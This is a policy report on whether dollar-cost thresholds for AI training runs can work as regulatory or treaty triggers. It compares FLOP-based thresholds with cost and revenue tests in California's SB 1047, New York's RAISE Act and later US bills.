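# Dollar-cost triggers for frontier AI regulation and the problem of measuring cost across countries

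## What a cost trigger is and how a training run gets a price

Governments that want to regulate the most powerful AI models need a rule that separates those models from the many thousands of ordinary ones. Some legislators have proposed a *cost trigger*, a rule under which legal duties begin once spending on a model passes a stated sum. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set the sum at $100 million. Such a sum is fairly easy to apply in California because developers subject to its law keep accounts in dollars and rent chips in roughly the same market. This report examines whether countries that sign a treaty could use a single sum to decide which AI training runs the treaty covers.

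A *training run* is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Developers carry out many runs while building a product, and the *final run* produces the released model. A run consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, mostly additions and multiplications, each called a *floating-point operation*, or FLOP. A *compute trigger* is a rule under which duties begin once training uses more than a stated number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and several US laws set theirs at 10^26. FLOP measure the amount of work, not its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Training is done on specialised chips, which companies rent by the *chip-hour*, meaning one AI chip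 working for one hour.

A legislator can explain $100 million to voters more easily than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A high dollar threshold also exempts universities, start-ups and hobbyists without the law having to define them. Supporters of compute triggers claim the same advantage for FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists "cost-tracking" among the useful features of training compute: more operations cost more, so a FLOP threshold keeps the burden on the best-funded companies.

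However, FLOP becomes a less reliable indicator of a developer's wealth over time. Heim and Koessler warn that as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed FLOP threshold catches more and more developers of modest means. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, made a related complaint on 30 November 2026, saying that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP could raise costs for smaller developers and give richer labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A dollar threshold follows a developer's means directly, so it avoids this problem or at least reduces it.

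Safety regulators care about the cost of a training run only because it indicates how much compute the run used, which in turn indicates what the model can do and how dangerous it might be. Heim and Koessler already call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for risk. Cost is a less direct proxy than compute, and the relationship between the two varies from country to country.

### From operations to dollars

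The link between money and computing is a short identity:

cost = (FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours the run needs, and multiplying that by the price per chip-hour gives the cost. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, did this calculation in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* to estimate the European and American compute thresholds in dollars.

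Clark assumed training on the H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip, which can do 2,000 trillion operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. The data sheet lists nearly twice that speed, but only with a shortcut that training generally cannot use. Real training never reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so Clark assumed that 40% of the speed does useful work. This leaves 8 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69.4 million at $2 each, a price that assumes a bulk discount. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which gives $104 million. The same method gives $10.4 million for 10^25 FLOP.

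That $104 million is an *imputed cost*, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by a benchmark price, and not an amount that any developer paid. A company that owns its chips would record quite different costs depending on whether it counted the whole purchase price of the hardware or only the part that the run used up.

Clark also calculated the cost on the A100, Nvidia's previous generation, at 60% utilisation and $0.80 an hour. The A100's hourly price is less than half the H100's, but the run needs about 148 million chip-hours and costs $119 million before any allowance for mishaps, compared with $69 million on the H100. Changing a single assumption in the H100 calculation changes the result by similar amounts. Every row below is for the same 10^26 FLOP and includes the 1.5 allowance.

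| Assumptions | Imputed cost |
|---|---|
| H100, FP8, 40% utilisation, $2 per chip-hour (Clark's case) | $104 million |
| The same, but 60% utilisation | $69 million |
| The same, but $3 per chip-hour | $156 million |
| The same, but 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half the speed | $210 million |
| A100, 16-bit numbers, 60% utilisation, $0.80 per chip-hour | $178 million |

The training run in Clark's example costs only 4% more than the $100 million threshold. It would cost less than that if utilisation rose from 40% to 42% or the hourly price fell by nine cents. By the same formula, $100 million buys about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP on Clark's H100s and about 5.6 × 10^25 on the A100s.

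These inputs can all differ between countries. Export controls may leave a country's developers with older chips. Utilisation depends on the engineers and the network connecting the chips. The hourly price depends on electricity prices, interest rates, how many chips local cloud companies own, and how hard those companies compete. So a developer with scarce, old hardware would reach a $100 million threshold with a smaller training run than a developer elsewhere, and a treaty that set the same dollar threshold for every country would apply at different amounts of computing in each.

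How much a twofold error matters depends on the treaty's purpose. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equals about six months of growth. That is probably tolerable if the aim is only to identify the few largest projects, but it looks worse to a government that suspects a rival of keeping its runs just below the threshold.

### Turning one country's money into another's

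The identity gives a price in whatever currency the developer pays in, and a treaty needs prices in a common currency. The *market exchange rate*, the rate at which currencies trade, is public and hard for a developer to dispute. But it moves daily, so a change in the rate alone could push a run near the threshold across it.

*Purchasing-power parity*, or PPP, is the conversion rate at which the same goods cost the same in two countries. Wages and local services tend to be cheaper in poorer countries, so a PPP rate usually converts spending there into more dollars than the market exchange rate does. Using PPP makes sense for an engineer's salary but much less for an imported chip, which a buyer pays for at the market exchange rate.

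A *transfer price* is what one part of a corporate group charges another. When a developer and its cloud provider belong to the same group, the group has considerable freedom to set the price recorded in the developer's accounts. Tax authorities test such prices against the *arm's-length price*, which is what unrelated parties would have agreed for the same transaction.

A *subsidy* is public support that lowers what the developer pays, such as a grant, cheap electricity, or free hours on a state-owned machine. The developer's accounts then show less than what it cost to provide the computing, and a trigger based on the developer's spending would count only that smaller amount.

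Suppose two companies in different countries each carry out Clark's 10^26 run on identical chips, and one government pays half the bill. The subsidized company reports $52 million and the other reports $104 million. Under a $100 million trigger, only the unsubsidized company has any duties, although both models used the same amount of computing. The treaty could avoid this by using imputed cost for everybody, with one benchmark price in one currency. But the cost would then be chip-hours times a constant, so the trigger would mostly measure chip use rather than spending.

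### What treaty drafts use now

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements on AI. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The agreement would create a coalition led by the US and China, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a monitored facility.

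That draft uses dollar figures only as illustration. Scher and colleagues note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their chart of existing models includes cost estimates based on October 2025 rental prices. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the 10^24 line would cost around a million dollars, which matches the result from Clark's assumptions. None of these figures has legal effect. A sister text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also sets its training ban and reporting duty in FLOP, in *Article IV*, which doesn't mention money.

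MIRI explains that a threshold would ideally be based on capabilities, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, which may be too late. A developer can estimate FLOP before a run starts, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. MIRI also repeats the point that FLOP track cost.

No proposal in the two main reviews of this literature states its trigger in money. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, of which four set thresholds and four leave them open. The four that set thresholds all ban training above a number of FLOP, and three also limit computing speed or the size of a chip cluster. The bans begin at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, or about $1 million to $1 billion at Clark's price. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cover proposals from 2023 onward and find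 that most use training compute, with thresholds as low as 10^21 FLOP. They also list other measures that researchers have suggested (model architecture, number of parameters, training data and estimated capabilities), but not cost. Two papers from 2026, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and *The Closing Window*, start from a cap on training compute.

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use financial intelligence to help track where chips go. For that purpose, a large payment is a clue to a hidden project, and its exact size hardly matters.

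These works mostly don't consider a cost trigger, and none argues against one. Any account of why is therefore a guess, but two reasons seem likely. First, the drafts rely on inspectors who can find chips and monitor their use, whereas confirming a cost would require contracts, invoices and the accounts of every company in the chain. Second, half the appeal of a cost trigger in domestic regulation is that it spares small developers, and a ban has no reason to spare them. If a run at 10^24 FLOP is too dangerous to allow, it is no safer when a poorly funded laboratory does it. Converting the lowest compute thresholds to dollars would also be slightly absurd, since 10^22 FLOP comes to about $10,000 at Clark's price.

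Counting FLOP requires conventions too. Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They would count only the main run, while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The rules must also cover different number formats. *Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It* text counts either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Still, negotiators could agree on such rules once and apply them unchanged in the US and China, whereas someone would have to keep revising a rule about the price of a chip-hour.

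Compute triggers have also run into problems in late 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Many of those models would fall below a 10^26 trigger. They would probably also fall below a $100 million trigger on computing costs, because computing cost rises with the number of operations and Clark's $104 million was the price of a full 10^26.

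The newest proposals have moved from FLOP to measures other than money. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to whom Kaplan was replying, had suggested limits that rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing in GPU-hours (chip-hours, in the terms used here), along with the type of chip and the kind of work. This is Clark's calculation without its last step, applying a price.

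## California's SB 1047 and its $100 million test

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to put a price on their computing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 to make developers of the largest models guard against disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers of these "covered models" would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and test it for dangerous abilities before release. According to the bill history in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), legislators amended the text ten times before passing it in late August. The sixth amendment added the $100 million condition.

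### How the money test entered the bill

The version of the bill that the California Senate passed in May, by 32 votes to 1, had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model trained with less that could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, what a 10^26 model could do in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains this second condition as an attempt to future-proof the bill. Developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, and a 10^26 threshold alone would miss the resulting models.

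The words "in 2024" fixed the standard at the level of ability a 10^26 run could produce that year, which smaller and smaller runs would reach. Deleting them would have made the standard whatever a 10^26 run could produce at the time, so it would have risen as methods improved. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Wiener had agreed to delete the words, but they were still in the bill in May.

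A critic in From the New World complained that the bill didn't name the benchmarks and that a good result on any of them might be enough to meet the condition. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* (2024) reports a related worry that the condition would eventually catch small models of no special danger. Startups were campaigning against the bill for a different reason. Many of them build on models that larger companies such as Meta release for anyone to download, and Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics feared the new liability would discourage those releases. No dollar threshold could have met that concern, because any threshold low enough to matter would still cover a company of Meta's size.

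Wiener first used the $100 million figure to describe the bill's reach. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote on 20 May that the requirements applied only to the most expensive models, which then cost over $100 million. He added that he was considering changes to the definition after meetings with startups, academics and open-source developers. Soon afterwards he announced at a town hall that the figure would become a separate condition. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

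By 5 June the bill had replaced the similar-performance condition with the $100 million cost condition, which removed two kinds of model from its coverage. The May version would have covered a model trained with only 3 × 10^25 FLOP if it matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26, but the June version would not. The June version would also have exempted a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if falling compute prices had brought its cost down to $80 million, whereas the May version would have covered it on its FLOP count alone. *Legal Considerations* explains that the old condition guarded against the definition becoming too narrow over time, and the new one against it becoming too broad.

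Supporters of AI regulation objected. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the 10^26 requirement was in effect dead, because he expected 10^26 FLOP to cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024, after which the dollar figure would decide every case. The May version would have grown stricter as training methods improved, while the June version would grow looser as computing got cheaper. Still, he thought the damage might be small, since the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. He also thought nobody could now honestly claim the bill threatened academics or small firms.

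Informed readers of the bill disagreed on whether its compute and cost conditions matched at the time. In July the law firm Foley (2024) called them similar, because a 10^26 run cost roughly $100 million. *Legal Considerations*, which appeared after the veto, put the cost above $100 million. Mowshowitz relied on Clark's figure of about $70 million for H100s, which leaves out the allowance for bugs and failures.

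In a letter of 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI startups, also criticized the $100 million threshold, calling it "largely meaningless" because startups routinely raised more than that to pay for training. This argument is weak because the test applied to the cost of computing for one model, not to a company's total funds. The model also had to exceed 10^26 FLOP, which, according to Wiener, no publicly released model did at the time. The firm had a better point about *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on new data. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model became responsible for the result, whatever the cost.

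Wiener accepted an amendment on this point two weeks later. Under the amendment, a developer would have duties only if the fine-tuning also used at least $10 million of computing, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The Assembly then passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and the Senate agreed to the changes.

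### What the final text would have measured

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the bill's final wording. Until 2027, a new model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing power, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". The bill also specifies how to calculate that cost.

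The words "of which" refer to the computing power, so the calculation excludes salaries and data. A developer could have spent $300 million on licensed books and expert-written examples, trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and had no duties under the bill.

The developer had to calculate training cost using "the average market prices of cloud compute". This is an imputed cost, like Clark's, whereas Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, says that a developer must "spend at least $100 million". On Clark's assumptions, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs about 42 million chip-hours. If the average market price is $2.50 an hour, the imputed cost is $104 million, and the developer would have duties under the bill even if it negotiated a rate of $1.60 and paid only $67 million. The imputed cost is the same if the developer owns its chips or borrows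 them from a parent company. The bill also capped fines at 10% of computing costs for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Mowshowitz approved of using average prices there, because a developer couldn't shrink its fine with creative bookkeeping.

The test used compute prices "at the start of training". The June version had asked for an assessment "at the time of training", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed the change. Some duties began before training, so a developer needed a price it could look up in advance. But it could only forecast the FLOP count at that point, so a run that lasted longer than planned might cross the threshold after those early duties were due. A developer near the threshold could also have waited for prices to drop before starting.

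The bill left the cost to be "reasonably assessed by the developer". California would not have published an official price, so a dispute over the right price would have ended up in court. The definition also did not list which work counted towards the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out recomputation and abandoned branches of training, but critics of that advice would count them. The choice can decide whether a model is covered, as Clark's example shows with its extra 50% for mishaps. Without the extra hours, his run uses 10^26 FLOP and costs $69 million. If they all count as training, the total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and $104 million, which meets both conditions.

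It's not clear who would have checked a developer's estimate of its own costs. Developers of covered models would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but a developer that put its cost at $95 million would have had no covered model and so no auditor. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a partial safeguard for rented chips, under which computing providers would have had to identify any customer that used enough capacity to train a covered model and assess what the customer intended. This safeguard would not have applied to developers that used their own chips.

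For fine-tuning, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. At Clark's price, before his allowance, that many FLOP cost about $21 million, so prices would have had to fall by more than half before the dollar threshold mattered. The late amendment also seems to have left a drafting error. The original developer kept some responsibility for modified copies of covered models, which the bill put in a separate category. Under the final wording, a copy belonged in that category if its fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new model nor a modified copy, though a court would probably have read the clause more sensibly.

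From 2026 the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. That index tracks household prices such as rent and food, which have little to do with the price of a chip-hour. If consumer prices rose 3% in a year while the price of computing halved, the threshold would rise to $103 million and would buy 2.06 times as much computing as before. The rounding is also much finer than the variation in the measured cost, which can change by $35 million depending on how one treats bugs.

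### A dial that turned one way

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the bill's FLOP thresholds by regulation, but changing the dollar thresholds would have required a new law. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the cost test was meant to exclude small companies. Calvin presents the fixed $10 million threshold as a guarantee that no agency could later extend the bill to small fine-tuning projects.

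The combination has an awkward consequence. A model had to pass both conditions, so the bill in effect applied above

the larger of 10^26 FLOP and ($100 million ÷ market price per FLOP)

and the agency controlled only the first of the two numbers. The Assembly committee wanted it to have this power partly because a 10^25 model might one day be able to cause catastrophic harm. But a 10^25 run costs about $7 million at Clark's price, or $10 million with his allowance. The agency could have lowered the FLOP figure to 10^25 and not one additional model of that size would have had duties. It could only ever have moved the effective line up, or back down as far as the dollar figure allowed. The committee's analysis half admits this, noting that if 10^26 runs became both cheap and dangerous, the legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself.

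Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the power to change thresholds gave regulators "far too much unchecked discretion", but the dollar figure was a fairly strong check. The same arrangement would be worse in a treaty. A treaty body could adjust the FLOP figure, but governments would have to renegotiate the cost threshold, the one that would need lowering as computing got cheaper.

### The veto

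Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computation or by their actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified without action from Congress.

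These are objections to size as a measure of danger, and they apply equally to a plain compute trigger. Wiener had removed the one condition that would have covered some small models, in response to complaints that the bill covered too much.

Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no developer had to make the calculation and no court had to decide what "average market prices" meant, so there is almost no evidence of whether the pricing rule would have worked. The drafters of a later California bill tried another way of sparing startups. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they kept a compute threshold and added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue. New York's legislators also eventually used company revenue in the RAISE Act.

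### Applying the rule to a foreign developer

Wiener wrote to the two investment firms that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such link to the state, and that courts generally presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. A treaty would largely avoid this argument, because each government would apply the rule to developers on its own territory. But a treaty couldn't copy the bill's definition of a developer, which covered only a "person", defined as individuals, companies and other *nongovernmental* organisations. An army or a ministry that trained its own model would have had no duties under the bill, and rival governments would worry most about those projects.

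The imputed price is useful for comparing developers across borders because it isn't affected by transfer prices or by grants that a government pays directly to a developer. However, the parties have to agree on the price, and SB 1047 has no method for choosing one when more than one market is involved.

The choice of chip alone can determine whether a developer has duties under the bill. Without any allowance for mishaps, Clark's 10^26 run costs less than $100 million on H100s and more than that on A100s. The bill doesn't specify whether the average price covers every chip that clouds offer or only the kind that the developer used. If it covers every chip, the average depends on how much old hardware is still for rent.

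Whether a run crosses the $100 million threshold can also depend on the customer's discount, unless everyone uses one average price. At $3 an hour instead of Clark's discounted $2, the same H100 run costs $104 million. A run of this size would occupy about 16,000 H100s for three months. Few customers buy that much at once, and they usually do so under private contracts, so published hourly rates may be a poor guide to prices for such large orders.

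Choosing which country's prices to use is harder still. Suppose that import restrictions push the price of an H100-hour to $4 in one country while it stays at $2 in California. The run would cost $139 million at local prices and $69 million at Californian ones. A developer in the first country could reasonably argue for the Californian price, and a treaty inspector would have no grounds in SB 1047's wording to refuse. If no Californian cloud rented the developer's chips, the only price would be a local one, in local currency, and the parties to the treaty would need a rule for converting it.

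Local prices can also bring subsidies back into the calculation. Suppose that a government pays half the cost of every chip-hour that its cloud companies sell, so that customers pay $1 for an H100-hour. The market price is then $1, and the imputed cost of the run is $35 million. Although the rule ignores subsidies to the developer, a subsidy to cloud companies that lowers the market price reduces the imputed cost in proportion.

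A treaty body could deal with most of this by publishing a benchmark price for each type of chip. Governments would then argue over the list, because a higher price for a chip means that its users reach $100 million with a smaller training run. Each country would want low prices for the chips its own developers use. Once settled, the list would in effect be a set of compute thresholds written in dollars.

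### Should either test be enough?

SB 1047 covered a model only if it met both the cost and compute conditions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) instead recommends separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger duties on its own.

Their main reason is that developers can substitute spending for computing, and vice versa. Human-written training data is expensive but takes no computing to produce, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer can therefore stay under a FLOP limit by buying more human data, or under a spending limit by generating more data by machine. Staying below either limit is enough to avoid a joint test, but under independent tests the developer has to stay below both, which is much harder.

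They also see each measure as a safeguard against errors or fraud in the other. A developer that trains on answers bought from another company's model may not know how much computing went into them, but it has an invoice showing what it paid.

Neither argument works with SB 1047's definition of cost, which is the FLOP count multiplied by a price. A false FLOP count therefore produces a false cost, and spending on human data isn't counted. Changing "and" to "or" would give the results in the last column below.

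| Market price of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys | Duties begin, if a model must pass both tests | Duties begin, if either test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $69 million (Clark's H100 case, no allowance) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $25 million | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

When computing is cheap, the "either" version is just a 10^26 compute trigger, and the dollar test has no effect. That is better for safety than a threshold that rises to 4 × 10^26, but a legislature could get the same result by deleting the dollar figure.

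So independent tests are only worth having if cost includes more than computing. Casper and colleagues would count all the technical costs of a project, including data, abandoned branches and testing, but not staff labour or hardware purchases. They allow reasonable estimates, some based on the market value of compute, and compare this to the way accountants estimate the "fair value" of an asset, but they want an itemised report that an auditor can check. SB 1047 did not provide for an audit of a developer's claim to be below its thresholds. A similar reporting rule could have filled that gap if it also covered developers somewhat below the thresholds.

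Wiener would have had trouble accepting the proposal, because independent tests cover more companies and his amendment was meant to cover fewer. Wages would be a further problem for a treaty. If a developer needs two million hours of expert work to write training examples, the data costs $100 million at $50 an hour, but $20 million at $10 an hour in a poorer country. Only a developer paying the higher wage would reach a $100 million cost trigger, even if the data and the model were identical. Converting at purchasing-power parity would narrow the gap but wouldn't suit imported chips, so the parties would need one exchange rate for labor and another for hardware. Invoices are also less reliable evidence when the seller belongs to the same group as the buyer or is backed by a government.

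A joint test like SB 1047's would let negotiators avoid the wage problem entirely, because no amount of spending on data could trigger duties. But it would not cover a developer that used expensive human data to stay just below 10^26 FLOP.

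## New York's RAISE Act and the change from training cost to company revenue

Less than nine months after Newsom's veto, New York's legislature passed a bill with almost the same $100 million test. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, required developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people. Party tallies from Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the bill, add up to 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate.

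Unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act became law, but about three months later a second law replaced its cost test with a test of company revenue.

### What the June 2025 version measured

The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), used three dollar thresholds to decide which models and developers it covered. It defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

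The $100 million total could only exempt a company whose frontier models were all distilled from someone else's, because anyone who trained a model of the expensive kind had, by definition, already spent that much. If each distilled model cost $6 million, the company would have had no duties until it made its seventeenth.

The bill defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The developer had to calculate it from the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". This is SB 1047's imputed cost, and each phrase the bill added settles a question that SB 1047 left open.

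The word "final" excludes abandoned runs. An earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate website, had counted all computing "used in training a model". Without Clark's 50% allowance for mishaps, a developer using H100s could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied. A court might still have counted hours lost to a restart as part of the final run.

A regulator can look up a "published" price, but it's probably higher than what a frontier developer pays, since large customers get private discounts.

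For a treaty, the most useful addition is the phrase "in the United States", which comes closer to an international benchmark than any other wording in the two states' bills. A French or Chinese developer whose model operated in New York would have calculated its costs at American prices, regardless of exchange rates, what its own chips cost or how much its government contributed. But the phrase provides no price for chips that American clouds don't rent out, and other governments may see little reason to let a rival's market set the price for everybody.

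Mowshowitz called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". But as with SB 1047, cheaper hardware would have let developers use more compute without reaching the threshold, and only a new law could have corrected that.

### Why distilled models had their own figure

In *knowledge distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Imitating the larger model's answers takes far less computing than learning the same skills from raw text. A distilled model can therefore be nearly as capable as the original while falling far below any threshold the original passed. The RAISE Act's definition covered only distillation that gave the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities".

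At Clark's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fourteenth of the main compute threshold. The clause restored a little of the coverage of capable small models that SB 1047 lost when its similar-performance condition was removed. It identified these models by how their developers made them, which is easier to establish than how well they score on unnamed benchmarks. It missed any small model that became capable through better training methods alone.

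The earlier print of the bill had no cost floor for distillation, so every distilled copy of a frontier model was itself a frontier model. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post imagined a hedge fund whose intern spends a couple of hundred dollars distilling one of Meta's largest models. The example is slightly unfair, because the fund would have had no duties unless it had also spent $100 million on frontier models. But a large developer would have had to treat each cheap distillation experiment as a new frontier model, and adding a cost floor removed that problem.

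The $5 million floor probably affected more models than companies. Mowshowitz reported a forecast by o3-pro, an OpenAI model, that by 2029 about six American companies would train frontier models and about six more would make distillations costing over $5 million. The $100 million total would have exempted most of the second group from any duties.

The clause also had gaps. It seems to have left out the computing that the larger model used to generate the training examples, because compute cost covered only the final training run. A model distilled from a distilled model was exempt, because the model being distilled had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million tests itself. A developer that paid to query another company's model might not have known whether that model met the tests. If the two companies were in different countries, a treaty inspector would need information from both.

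### Revenue replaces cost

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the text she signed still had the compute-cost thresholds, but she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the replacement bill on 8 January 2026, and AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does*, citing the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, says Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so New York may formally have had a cost trigger in force for eight days, too short a time to test it.

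The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and no longer contains the clause on distillation. The law uses a dollar threshold only to define a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

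Under SB 1047 and the June 2025 bill, a developer had no duties for a model that missed the cost threshold. Under the amended law, every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a basic report when it releases the model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report their risk assessments and help pay for the office that oversees them. The dollar figure now affects only how much a developer must do. A company with no model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties, whatever its revenue.

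The $500 million threshold comes from California's SB 53, the 2025 law that followed SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 had set it at $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two revenue thresholds as identical and suggests that this may make it easier for developers to comply in several states. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendment looks like a compromise over how strict the law should be and how closely it should match California's. That makes it weak evidence against cost triggers, since nobody had yet tried to calculate a compute cost under the old definition.

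Illinois then adopted the same thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must also have a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

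In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a revenue threshold of $50 million for a developer to have any duties and one of $500 million for the heavier duties. The lower threshold would bring back a dollar minimum for having any duties, which New York had just removed, so a developer with a 10^26 model and less than $50 million in revenue would have no duties.

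### Spending as a trigger

None of the three state laws now has a cost test. Legislators in Massachusetts (S.2630) and Michigan also proposed frontier AI bills in 2025, but neither state had enacted one when Illinois became the third to do so. The clearest remaining dollar threshold for AI development is federal, and it applies to a company's total spending rather than the cost of one model.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a successor to part of their draft, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), its large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, while its very large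 tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says that the large tier's totals cover the previous 36 months, so an average of about $333 million a year would meet its spending requirement.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts amounts that a company pays or incurs for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether it has "expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized" them. If a company buys $2 billion of chips and spreads the cost over four years, its yearly accounts show $500 million, but the bill appears to count the full $2 billion. This prevents a company from changing its status through bookkeeping. The bill doesn't specify how to divide the cost of chips used both to train models and to serve customers.

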